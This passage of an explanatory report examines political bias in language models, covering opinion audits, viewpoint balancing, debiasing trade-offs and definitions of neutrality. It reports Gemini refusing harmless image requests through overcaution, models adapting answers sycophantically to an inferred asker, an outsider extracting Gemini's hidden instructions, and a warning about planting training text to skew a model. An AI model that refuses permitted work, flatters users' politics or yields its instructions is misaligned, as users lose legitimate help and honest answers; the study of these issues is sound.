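When given no role, most of the models took economically left-wing and socially liberal positions. Most could argue for more extreme versions of those views when given a suitable role. They mostly did not produce authoritarian positions of the left or right, or positions that combined free-market economics with social liberalism. The share of the map that a model covered ranged from under 1% for Claude 2.1 to 67% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 covered about 1%.

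A model can cover a wide range of political positions and still lean strongly to one side by default. GPT-5 mini covered about 62% of the map, but without a role it was among the most left-wing and liberal models in the study. GPT-4 covered less, about 45%, and its default was near the centre. A developer who wanted to reduce political bias would therefore have to decide whether to move the default, widen the range, or both.

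The results don't show that any company chose these limits. A model may fail to take a position because of refusal training, because it saw few good examples, or because it plays the role badly, which is why Azzopardi and Moshfeghi describe the models as "unwilling or unable". They used only one set of prompts and did not judge the quality of the arguments.

A missing position isn't always a fault. A developer could have good reasons to stop a model from writing propaganda for a dictatorship, although a history teacher might want an example of it. Those reasons don't obviously apply to free-market liberalism, which has elected supporters in many countries. The developer can't work out which gaps to close from the size of the model's window.

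### Balancing viewpoints

Viewpoint balancing means training or instructing a model to present more than one side of a disputed question. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains models to give several viewpoints in a single answer. A developer using any such method has to decide which questions need balance, how many sides each one has, and which views to leave out.

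Hardly anyone wants a balanced answer about whether the Earth is flat, so the developer needs a list or rule to decide which questions get one. A list written in California would probably include abortion and gun control, but it might leave out the future of the monarchy in Britain or caste quotas in India. Users in those countries could then get one-sided answers to questions that divide their country.

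The number of sides a model presents can change how much space each view gets. In an answer with equal space for and against a higher federal minimum wage, supporters get half. But some opponents would keep the present rate, some would leave wages to the states and some would abolish the minimum. If the model gives these three positions and the case for a rise equal space, supporters get only a quarter. The developer could also divide supporters into those who want $12, $15 and $20 an hour, which would bring their share back to half. All three answers give every listed position equal space, so the developer needs some other reason to choose one list over another.

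The developer also needs a way to exclude marginal views, because an answer that included all of them would be too long. Suppose 8% of adults want to abolish the minimum wage. A model would mention abolition with a 5% cut-off but not with a 10% one. A cut-off based on the opinions of economists or members of Congress could produce a different list. Any rule based on popularity also favours views that are already common, and in many places it would have excluded the views of early opponents of slavery.

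A developer can avoid some of these problems by letting users ask for more positions or choose their own format. The first answer still matters, because many people won't ask for a second. Later tests of political even-handedness use matched requests from opposing sides, and their designers also have to choose the issues and pairs.

### Instructions to raters and models

The instructions that raters follow often use words such as "respectful" and "balanced". Suppose two raters are told to choose the more respectful and accurate of two drafts about immigration, which differ only in that one says "illegal immigrants" and the other "undocumented immigrants". One rater might think the first phrase insults people, while the other thinks the second hides the fact that they broke the law.

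The company can list approved terms, but if it leaves the choice to the raters, the result depends on whom it hired. Written definitions help, but the pathologists had written standards and still needed a vote.

Training can also turn a modest majority among raters into near-uniformity in the model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer "undocumented", and the model originally used the two phrases equally often. In the idealised mathematics of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the odds that the trained model uses "undocumented" are:

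odds = (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(1/β)

Engineers set the number β to limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. If β is 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model uses the preferred phrase 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds rise to about 58 to 1, and it uses the phrase more than 98% of the time. Engineers may choose β to keep the model fluent or stop it from exploiting errors in the reward, but their choice also determines how much of the minority's preference survives.

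System prompts also depend on interpretation. Researchers tested a debiasing prompt that instructed a model to "Treat all genders equally" and gave the example that an engineer could be any gender. Equal treatment might mean never mentioning gender or explaining why women are underrepresented in engineering. The example suggests the first reading but doesn't rule out the second. When a prompt is vague, the model's earlier training largely determines how it responds, so a company that writes "be balanced" may be relying on its raters' idea of balance. xAI's instruction that Grok should rely on independent analysis was similarly open to interpretation.

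### Correcting one bias can worsen another

That debiasing prompt comes from *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, in which Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested whether correcting one kind of bias affects others. They applied four techniques to ten fairly small models (1 to 7 billion parameters), targeting gender, race, religion or profession bias one at a time. They measured all four kinds of bias after each of the 160 experiments, for a total of 640 evaluations.

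Two of the techniques change the numbers that pass through a model as it processes text. The researchers gave the model contrasting phrases, such as "He is" and "She is", and used the differences between its internal responses to find a direction associated with gender. Logit steering removes that direction at one layer near the end of the model, and activation patching removes it at the last five layers. Choosing the phrases already involves a judgement, because a direction built from "Black person" and "White person" may miss stereotypes about Hispanic people. The third technique, BiasEdit, alters some of the model's stored numbers so that stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences become equally likely, and the fourth is a written prompt.

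The researchers scored the models with a collection of short examples called StereoSet. One begins "My neighbor is Hispanic" and offers three continuations. The stereotypical one is that he doesn't speak English, the anti-stereotypical one is that he went to college and teaches, and the irrelevant one is about dogs' tails. The stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype. The coherence score is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of the relevant sentences to the irrelevant one. An overall score combines them:

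overall score = coherence × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) ÷ 50

This formula sets a target of choosing the stereotype exactly half the time. It also sets how much coherence is worth giving up for less stereotyping. A model with a coherence score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 72 overall. If a correction brings its stereotype score to 50 but reduces its coherence to 70, its overall score falls to 70. Someone who cared more about stereotypes could reasonably prefer the corrected model.

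The corrections significantly improved the overall score for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of cases, and significantly worsened scores in 31.5% of evaluations on untargeted dimensions. Attempts to correct racial bias, for example, lowered the average score for profession by 3.2 points and the score for race itself by 1.7. BiasEdit reduced stereotypes in the targeted category most often, in 72.5% of runs compared with 45% for the prompt, but its results varied the most.

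Chand and colleagues think this happens because models represent these categories in overlapping ways. Text about religion often mentions ethnicity, family roles and jobs, so a change to one affects the others. That explanation is plausible. However, the 31.5% doesn't measure only increases in prejudice, because a correction can also lower the overall score by making the model less coherent. Religion had only 78 examples, so small changes could noticeably shift its results. StereoSet also reflects stereotypes from modern English-speaking societies, and critics have questioned the quality of its examples. Larger models lost less coherence in the study, so the rate of harm could be lower in today's leading chatbots.

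Even occasional side effects of this kind force a developer to rank biases. Suppose a correction improves a model's gender score by 4 points and worsens its religion score by 3. Whether to release it depends on how much a point on each score matters, and a developer who measures only gender bias will make that judgement without noticing. Chand and colleagues recommend testing every correction on several kinds of bias. Such tests would reveal the trade-off, but the developer would still have to decide whether to accept it.

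### Google's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that made pictures of people. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explains that Gemini rewrote each request and passed it to a separate image model, Imagen 2. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that Peter Gostev, an outside AI expert, got Gemini to reveal its instructions and saw that its rewritten requests explicitly mentioned different ethnicities. Google had not confirmed that instruction when Tom's Guide described it.

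Google had a reason to correct the pictures. In a Washington Post investigation cited by The Verge, another image generator drew only white people when asked for "a productive person". OpenAI had introduced a similar correction for its DALL·E image generator in 2022. It was meant to make pictures better reflect the world's population when a request such as "firefighter" did not specify race or gender.

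Gemini applied its correction where it made no sense. Asked for a German soldier from 1943, it produced pictures of what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. Gizmodo (2024) also mentions Black Vikings. Some users could not get pictures of white people at all. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes a user who asked for a white family. Gemini refused on the grounds that it could not specify ethnicity or race, but then drew a Black family on request.

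On the day Google suspended the feature, Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke". Google had at first defended the general aim. It said in a statement quoted in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* that showing a wide range of people was generally good because people around the world used Gemini, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here".

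Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave a fuller explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but had failed to account for cases that "should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google wanted it to refuse to create pictures of any group or to produce false historical images. The company turned off pictures of people while it worked on the feature.

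This explanation is credible but incomplete. No one's idea of fairness required pictures of Black Nazi soldiers, so Google could call them errors without taking a side on diversity. The uneven refusals also look more like the result of a badly set filter than of a policy against white families, although staff had presumably judged which requests were sensitive. Brookings (2024) placed the episode in a wider pattern, in which attempts to correct image generators either left the pictures too uniform or added diversity where it was inappropriate.

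Even with the errors fixed, someone would still have to decide what Gemini should draw when a request doesn't specify race. Raghavan thought users who asked for football players or someone walking a dog might want to see a range of people. But a user in Nigeria or Japan might expect most of the players to look like those in the local league.

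## Whose opinions models express

A developer could try to base its target on public opinion instead of having its staff choose one. Researchers have built tests, known as opinion audits, that measure how closely a model's answers resemble those of a country or a social group. An audit might show that a model answers more like wealthy liberals than like pensioners, but that result alone doesn't establish that anyone should correct the model.

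### How an opinion audit works

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set out the standard method:

1. Choose multiple-choice questions from a professional survey that thousands of people have already answered.
2. Give the model each question with lettered options, and record the probability it assigns to each letter.
3. Set aside any "refused" option and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 100%. The result is the model's opinion distribution.
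4. Compare it with the shares of people who chose each option.

Some companies don't reveal these probabilities, so auditors may instead ask a question many times or have the model state percentages.

The table gives invented figures for how the public and a model answer a survey question about how much a higher minimum wage would help low-paid workers. It includes running totals from the top.

| Answer | Public | Model | Public, running total | Model, running total | Gap between totals |
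|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| A fair amount | 30% | 80% | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Not much | 20% | 10% | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| Not at all | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Santurkar and colleagues compare the two distributions with a measure called the 1-Wasserstein distance. It is the least work that would turn one distribution into the other, counting both how many answers have to move and how many options they cross. For options in a fixed order, it equals the sum of the gaps in the last column, here 60 points or 0.6. The alignment score for a question with *N* options is:

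score = 1 − distance ÷ (*N* − 1)

The model therefore scores 1 − 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.8. A perfect match scores 1, and the worst possible mismatch scores 0. The audit's overall score is the average across all questions.

This distance accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a country answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would score 0.67 and one that always answered "not at all" would score 0. Simpler measures would rate the two models as equally wrong. The score also treats neighbouring options as equally far apart, although the step from "not much" to "not at all" may matter more to people than the step from "a great deal" to "a fair amount".

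A model can score highly without capturing anyone's views. In the example, a model that gave each option 25% regardless of the question would score 0.83, higher than the model in the table.

### The first audits

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and 60 groups within it. Each group was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

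Base models expressed opinions closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The OpenAI models trained further on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and high-income people, a group that resembled the raters OpenAI had described. All the models poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons, and OpenAI had recruited almost no raters over 65.

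After this training, the later model text-davinci-003 leaned towards liberals but matched them less well than the base model davinci did. Davinci scored 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with very conservative people, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.661. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, whereas real liberals disagree with one another. The small base model ada scored highest with every income and ideological group. It may have done well partly because it spread its answers widely, like the model that gave each option 25%.

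Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method across countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, using a similarity measure that ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

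When the model was asked how someone from a particular country would respond, its answers moved towards that country's, sometimes by relying on a stereotype. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model's figure was under 1% by default and 74% when it was asked how a Russian would answer. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages.

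### What holds for current models

These models are several generations old, but newer ones still tend to lean left on political questionnaires. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates answer before elections. All 66 fell in a narrow centre-left region, and neither a model's country of origin nor its release date predicted its position. Leading models agreed with one another more than politicians from the same Swiss party did.

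Barmettler then gave nine leading models official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always refused. The other eight mostly agreed best with centrist parties, and a model's place on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. GPT-5.4 picked the winning side 98% of the time and Grok 4.20 only 60%. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, both progressive and conservative, which looks more like resistance to change than a political slant. The prompts gave each vote's title and date, so a model may have learned the result in training, which makes the match with voters weaker evidence. Even so, a developer who corrected these models for their left-wing lean on the questionnaire could push their referendum votes to the right of centre.

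Models also still lean towards Western countries. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three current models' advice on personal dilemmas with the values people reported in surveys in ten countries. The advice was generally more individualist than people's own answers, with the largest gap for Nigeria. Japan was the exception, because the models relied on a traditional stereotype that no longer matches Japanese survey answers.

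Many researchers attribute models' Western values to English training text, but *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found similar values in Qwen models trained heavily on Chinese. It attributes the pattern more to the test, which consisted of ten questions in English, than to the training data. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) tested seven models in eight languages and found that asking in a country's own language brought answers closer to the opinions of its people. This conflicts with the 2023 result, which came from one model and three languages.

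Current models also imitate some groups better than others. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models predict individual Americans' answers to survey questions. On vaccine safety, the models' average error was 1.4 to 2.7 times as large for Republicans as for Democrats. A developer who used such simulations to gauge public opinion would misjudge one party more than the other.

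### When the format makes the answer

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argued in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that audits produce much of what they find by making models choose between fixed answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree", which few people ask a chatbot to do. They studied the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements offer no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had used prompts that forced models to choose one of the options.

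Without a prompt that forced a choice, even the most compliant of ten models failed to pick a single option about a quarter of the time, and several almost never picked one. In a sample of these replies, 63% gave arguments on both sides. Some models picked an option when the prompt demanded an answer, but GPT-4 mostly still didn't, even when the prompt added that the user's grandmother would die. An audit that forces a choice would therefore record a position for a model that normally doesn't take one.

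Small changes in wording, such as asking for its "view" instead of its "thoughts", also led GPT-3.5 to contradict itself on 23 of the 62 statements across ten versions of the same request. These changes could move its position on the test further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When Röttger and colleagues asked for a short opinion piece instead of a letter, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and never the reverse. This pattern suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement regardless of the politics. The researchers recommend testing models in the situations where people use them and limiting conclusions to those situations.

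Some of the same researchers then built a test on that advice, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). They collected 3,916 writing requests from real conversations, such as "write a blog about", and replaced the subject with each of 212 political issues. With neutral, positive and negative versions of every issue, this produced 2.49 million prompts. Another model classified the resulting texts as for, against or neutral.

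The slant did not disappear in ordinary essays and blog posts, where a forced choice can't explain it. Eight models from late 2024 each had a clear default, sometimes a neutral one, on more than 70% of issues. The researchers had data on American voters for 20 issues, and the models were closer to Democrats on 17 of them. On some issues they went further than Democrats. Democrats split almost evenly on the death penalty, but at least about three-quarters of the models' texts that took a side would have had to oppose it to produce the overall lean. The voters were volunteers on a website, and the 20 issues may not be typical, so the exact gap is uncertain.

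*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) repeated the approach for the Swedish election with 107 issues. GPT had a clear default on 84 of them, and that default was neutral on 77. Claude and DeepSeek had a clear default on fewer than half. Today's models may differ from one another more than the models of 2024 did, although the two tests used different issues.

### Audits that vary the speaker

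In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) kept the fixed questions but changed who was supposedly answering. They had seven models take the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented characters, including a Sri Lankan athletics coach and a historian from Ankara. They defend the multiple-choice format as the only practical one for more than 260 million answers, and cite evidence that models lean the same way across different questionnaires.

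Most characters still ended up on the libertarian left. The larger models spread them over 37% to 49% of the political map, and the smaller ones over 14% to 35%. Adding the label "right-authoritarian" to the characters moved every model in that direction. The label "left-libertarian" moved three of the four smaller models to the right on economics, so the smaller models did not reliably follow even a plain instruction. Rewording the prompts shifted the results for both large and small models, which supports the earlier criticism of the test.

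The opinions a model expresses also depend on who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models three standard political tests and varied only what the prompt said about the asker. They conclude that audits partly measure how models adapt to whoever seems to be asking. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models adapt strongly to a user's stated politics and much less to other personal details. A model's audit score may therefore not reflect the answers a conservative user gets after mentioning how they vote.

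Wording still affects a model's measured opinions in longer conversations. In *PoliticsBench*, models went through four stages of a role-play and took firmer positions as the pressure grew, but their scores became more sensitive to paraphrasing. Other tests avoid survey questions by having people rate a model's slant or by sending the model matched requests from opposing sides.

The audits found a left-wing lean in questionnaires, essays and role-play, which makes it hard to dismiss as an artefact. Its size is much less certain, and its direction changed on the Swiss referendums. An auditor can defend a statement such as "this model's essays favour carbon cuts" more easily than "this model is left-wing".

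### From a mismatch to a correction

Even a perfect audit would not show that a developer should change a model. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe and warn against optimising for it. Durmus and colleagues likewise make no definitive claim about the ideal level of representation. A developer who wants to correct the mismatch also has to assume that a model should express opinions in the same proportions as the public.

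The premise that a model's opinions should match the public's has some appeal. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may influence what they think, and matching the public would stop a company's staff, or the raters it happened to hire, from giving their own views extra weight. It would also help people over 65, whose views the early models matched badly. No one has offered a good reason for that mismatch.

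Matching the distribution of public opinion would make a chatbot behave strangely. If 60% of the public wanted a higher minimum wage, the model would recommend one to 60 users in every 100 and argue against it to the other 40. Each user would see one opinion chosen by chance, and the public's disagreement would be visible only in the company's statistics.

If the developer had the model always give the majority's answer, the views of 40% of the public would be missing from its output. Audits based on majorities can also exaggerate differences between groups. If 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans agreed with a statement, the two majorities would disagree, yet the parties' alignment score would be 0.96. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found many Pew questions on which the parties had different majority answers but similar distributions.

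### Which public, and when

A developer also has to decide whose opinions to count, and the choice can change which answer the model is meant to favor. When asked to choose between democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans chose the economy. The average for the United States, Turkey and Russia would be 58% if each country counted equally, or about 53% if they were weighted by population. The developer would therefore aim for a majority for democracy if it served mainly Americans, but a majority for the economy if it served all three countries.

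Counting only users' opinions would respect the people who rely on the product, but users are not a random sample of citizens, and they can switch providers. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) examines what could happen if Democrats and Republicans favoured different chatbots and each company trained its model on feedback from its own users. Each company could then match its model to its users while the models moved further apart in the opinions they express.

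Counting citizens would include people who never use a chatbot but are affected by other people's use of one. It would still leave out some of the people with the most at stake. For example, one question in the World Values Survey is whether employers should favour people of their own country over immigrants when jobs are scarce. A national sample contains few of the people who hope to immigrate, though their prospects depend on the answer.

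Opinions also change. The surveys behind OpinionQA date from 2017 to 2021, so a model that matched them perfectly today would express what the public thought several elections ago. A developer could match the model to new surveys every month, but its advice would then change after every scandal or terrorist attack. Averaging surveys over many years would make the advice steadier but give more weight to views that people have abandoned.

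### When the majority is wrong

Matching a model's answers to public opinion is hardest to defend when most people hold a prejudice or believe something false. One question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether men make better business executives than women. In a country where 70% agreed, a matched model would tell seven in ten users that men do, including a woman deciding whether to seek promotion and an employer choosing between candidates. If 55% of people there believed that antibiotics cure colds, the model would give bad medical advice to more than half of the users who asked.

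Hardly anyone defends matching in such cases. A supporter could limit it to questions on which reasonable people disagree, leaving out settled facts and views that demean a group. That restriction is sensible, but the developer needs a standard other than the survey to apply it, because the 70% figure for executives looks the same in a survey as 70% support for a higher minimum wage.

Once the developer has such a standard, it needs public opinion only for the questions that the standard doesn't settle. A supporter might reply that these would still include many important questions, among them most of those that divide political parties. That is a good reply, but people also disagree about which questions are unsettled. Someone who thinks abortion is murder, for example, doesn't think a model should follow the polls on it.

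The model could also report opinion without sharing it. It could say that 70% of people in a country think men make better executives, and then explain what the evidence shows. A historian or a campaign manager needs to know what people believe, even when those beliefs are wrong. But in an audit that scores the model's own choice against public opinion, the model would lose points for rejecting the majority's view.

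Mismatches are most useful as a reason to investigate. If a model matches older people badly because a company recruited no older raters, the company has found a flaw in how it gathered judgements. If the model matches a prejudiced majority badly because the company trained it not to demean women, nothing needs fixing, even though the score could be identical. Asking people how a model should behave would provide different evidence, since someone can hold a strong opinion and still not want a chatbot to promote it.

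### Three kinds of pluralism

Matching a population's views is only one way to accommodate disagreement in a model's answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ideals that would produce different answers to a question about raising the minimum wage.

Under *Overton pluralism*, the model presents every reasonable answer, so a user asking about the federal minimum wage would read the cases for raising it, keeping it at the present rate, and leaving wages to the states. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. This risks false balance, where a weak position gets the same standing as a strong one. To avoid this, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has.

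Under *steerable pluralism*, the model faithfully takes on a perspective when someone asks for it. A user could ask for a trade unionist's view or a libertarian's and get an answer that people who hold that view would recognise. The developer has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as "Russian" can produce a caricature.

*Distributional pluralism* requires the model to give each answer as often as a chosen population does. It suits researchers who test a survey on a model before paying for real respondents. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would repeat a harmful opinion in proportion to its popularity, and ask which population a general chatbot should match.

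An opinion audit directly tests only the distributional ideal. It can also test part of steerability, because the auditor can tell the model to answer as a Republican and compare its answers with those of Republicans. This works for groups that pollsters have surveyed, but not for a philosophical position such as utilitarianism. A model could also match a group's percentages while giving reasons its members would reject.

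The audit can't test Overton pluralism. A model that would explain every side of the minimum wage debate in conversation still has to choose one letter in the audit, and that letter doesn't show what the explanation would cover. To test for Overton pluralism, someone has to read the model's full answer and check it against a list of reasonable views. Surveys can help to draw up that list by showing which views many people hold.

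Sorensen and colleagues present evidence that the usual training on human preferences makes models less distributionally pluralistic, meaning that their answers match the spread of opinions in a population less closely. This is a defect in a model used to simulate surveys, but it may not matter in a chatbot meant to lay out the main positions every time, because that chatbot should give everyone much the same answer.

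The ideals can also conflict over the same text. When researchers used *IssueBench* to ask GPT-4o-mini for positive writing, on 77 of the 212 issues most of its texts favoured the position but also mentioned points against it. Those additions are an improvement under Overton pluralism but a fault under steerable pluralism, because the user asked for one side and got some of the other.

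## What political neutrality could mean and how it is measured

Developers who don't want a chatbot to copy public opinion often say it should be politically neutral. Neutrality can refer to what a developer intends, how a model treats people with different politics, or how it affects users' opinions. A chatbot can be neutral in one of these ways but not the others.

### Aim, treatment and effect

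*Neutrality of aim* means that the people who build a chatbot don't intend to help any political side. Suppose a company hires contractors to write example replies and never mentions politics. If most of the contractors favour a higher minimum wage, the chatbot may argue for one, although nobody at the company wanted that. The company's aim was neutral, but outsiders would struggle to confirm it because they can't observe intentions.

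*Neutrality of treatment* means that people on opposing sides get the same quality of help. If one user asks for a speech in favour of making voters show photo ID and another asks for one against it, a chatbot that is neutral in this sense writes both with equal care or declines both. Anyone can test this by sending both requests and comparing the replies.

*Neutrality of effect* means that using a chatbot doesn't move people towards one side overall. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which people discussed politics with several language models. Although the researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone, the conversations made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points.

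A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people vote by penalising it whenever their stated voting intentions change. Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argues that such a model would learn to stop people from changing their minds. It might hide important facts or lie. A voter who learns that a candidate has broken a promise has a good reason to switch, and a useful chatbot would provide that information.

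Equal treatment can also have unequal effects. If a chatbot explains both sides of the minimum wage debate equally well to people who have heard only one, more of them may move towards the side that is new to them. Most tests of political neutrality avoid this problem by examining only the text of a model's answers, not their effects on readers.

### Why full neutrality may be impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Their paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argues that no chatbot can fully achieve it. No point on the political spectrum is neutral, because the moderate views between left and right are political views too. Refusing to answer isn't neutral either, since inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. For example, a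 chatbot that refused to discuss the minimum wage would leave users with whatever they had heard elsewhere, which might suit the side with the larger advertising budget. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance.

Political neutrality is also hard to achieve for technical reasons. A model picks up the leanings of its training text and raters. Because its output is partly random, even a model that was balanced on average could give slanted individual answers.

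These arguments work better against some kinds of neutrality than others. A centrist chatbot isn't neutral, but a chatbot can give a socialist and a libertarian equal help without being centrist. The argument about silence concerns effects, and doesn't show that a developer can't treat users alike. Fisher and colleagues also accept that *neutrality of justification* may be possible for people who share values such as tolerance. It requires only that the reasons for a rule don't depend on one way of life being better than another. A company could meet this requirement by having its chatbot write both voter ID speeches on the grounds that the company owes every user the same respect.

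The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Fisher and colleagues build on this idea with eight techniques for approximating neutrality. The table shows each technique applied to a question about raising the federal minimum wage.

| Applies to | Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
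| One answer | Avoidance | It gives the current rate, $7.25, and no recommendation | Stating the rate can look like endorsing it |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable position | Someone has to decide which are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as partial | The answer may still sway the user |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Users in Texas and California get the same answer | Everyone may get the same slant |
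| One system | Reflective neutrality | The answer matches each user's politics | It can reinforce what users already think |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | Users who know of a bias can still be influenced by it |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different slants compete | Most current models lean the same way |

A developer can't use all of these kinds of neutrality at once. A chatbot with uniform neutrality would give a union organiser and a restaurant owner the same answer, while one with reflective neutrality would give each of them the answer they already favoured. Both people might call the second chatbot fair, although it would tell them opposite things.

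Deciding which technique suits which question is another value judgement. Fisher and colleagues decided that models should give several viewpoints on ordinary political questions but answer directly when a question concerned rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They then tested several models, which newer ones have since replaced. GPT-4o answered 65% of the human rights questions directly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 69% of them and avoided another 17%.

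The Universal Declaration of Human Rights bans slavery, and few people want a balanced answer about whether slavery should be legal. But the Declaration also includes a right to paid holidays, which US federal law doesn't guarantee to private-sector workers. A developer who exempted every right in the Declaration from balanced treatment would be taking a side in a current political dispute.

### Approval from opposing sides

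Stray offers a more exact standard, *maximum equal approval*, based on Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. On a controversial question, researchers would show possible answers to people on each side and ask whether each answer fairly represents their view, among others. The chatbot should then give the answer with the highest level of approval shared by all sides.

Suppose supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage rate three answers:

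| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends $15 and briefly mentions objections | 80% | 40% |
| Sets out both cases in detail | 60% | 60% |
| Says the issue is complicated and explains little | 30% | 30% |

Under Stray's standard, a developer would choose the second answer, which has 60% approval on both sides. The first answer has the same average approval, so averages alone would give a developer no reason to reject it. The third also has equal approval on both sides, but only 30%.

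The standard is ambiguous about a fourth answer that 75% of supporters and 62% of opponents would approve of. Stray asks in one place for equal approval from each side, which would rule this answer out. Elsewhere, Stray asks for the highest approval that all sides can reach, which would favour it. The second version seems better, because strict equality would reject an answer that each side likes more than the alternatives.

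Even the best answer may get little approval. On heated topics, people on both sides tend to see careful news reports as biased, a pattern called the hostile media effect. Stray suggests that the best answer about whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might satisfy only 20% of each side.

A camp can also be wrong about the facts. Stray replies that fairness rests on the equal dignity of people and doesn't require their views to be equally good. He thinks a chatbot usually doesn't need to hedge about the shape of the Earth, but should include the best flat-Earth arguments for a user who believes them. That is a respectful way to talk to one person, but it is riskier as a general rule, because people who believe something false may approve only of answers that treat it as an open question, and those answers would be less accurate for everyone else.

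The result also depends on how researchers divide people into groups. If 80% of workers and 40% of employers approve of an answer, each party is half workers and half employers, and party makes no further difference, then 60% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans will approve. The answer looks neutral between the parties, although workers are twice as likely as employers to approve of it.

With a third camp, the standard can favor an answer that two of the three camps like much less than the alternative. Suppose one answer gets 70%, 65% and 10% approval from the three camps, and another gets 30%, 30% and 12%. The second answer wins because its lowest approval figure is higher. Stray wants to protect minorities and accepts that this requires giving small groups equal standing. But then a group that dislikes almost every answer can control the outcome, so the result depends heavily on who counts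 as a group.

He would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. He also warns that someone could plant text in a model's training data to make a position look more popular than it is.

Nobody could run a survey for every question users ask, so Stray suggests training a model to predict what each side would say. That would be practical, but any errors would favour the groups the model predicted best. Current models simulate Republicans' opinions on vaccine safety less accurately than Democrats'.

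### Asking users which way an answer leans

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had users rate the slant of models' answers. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt led many of the models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted.

Researchers who measure slant by users' perceptions don't have to decide for themselves which arguments are left-wing. Companies also care about these perceptions, because people who think a chatbot is slanted may stop using it. But treating users' perceptions as the right baseline is itself a value judgement. An answer that accurately reports unwelcome evidence could look slanted to many readers, while a flattering or vague one could look neutral.

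The measured slant also depends on which users rate the answers. If Republicans rate an answer 2 points left of centre and Democrats rate it neutral, the average is 1 point left in an evenly split sample but only half a point left in a sample with three Democrats for every Republican. Users in Sweden might see the same answer as right-wing.

### Grading single answers and matched requests

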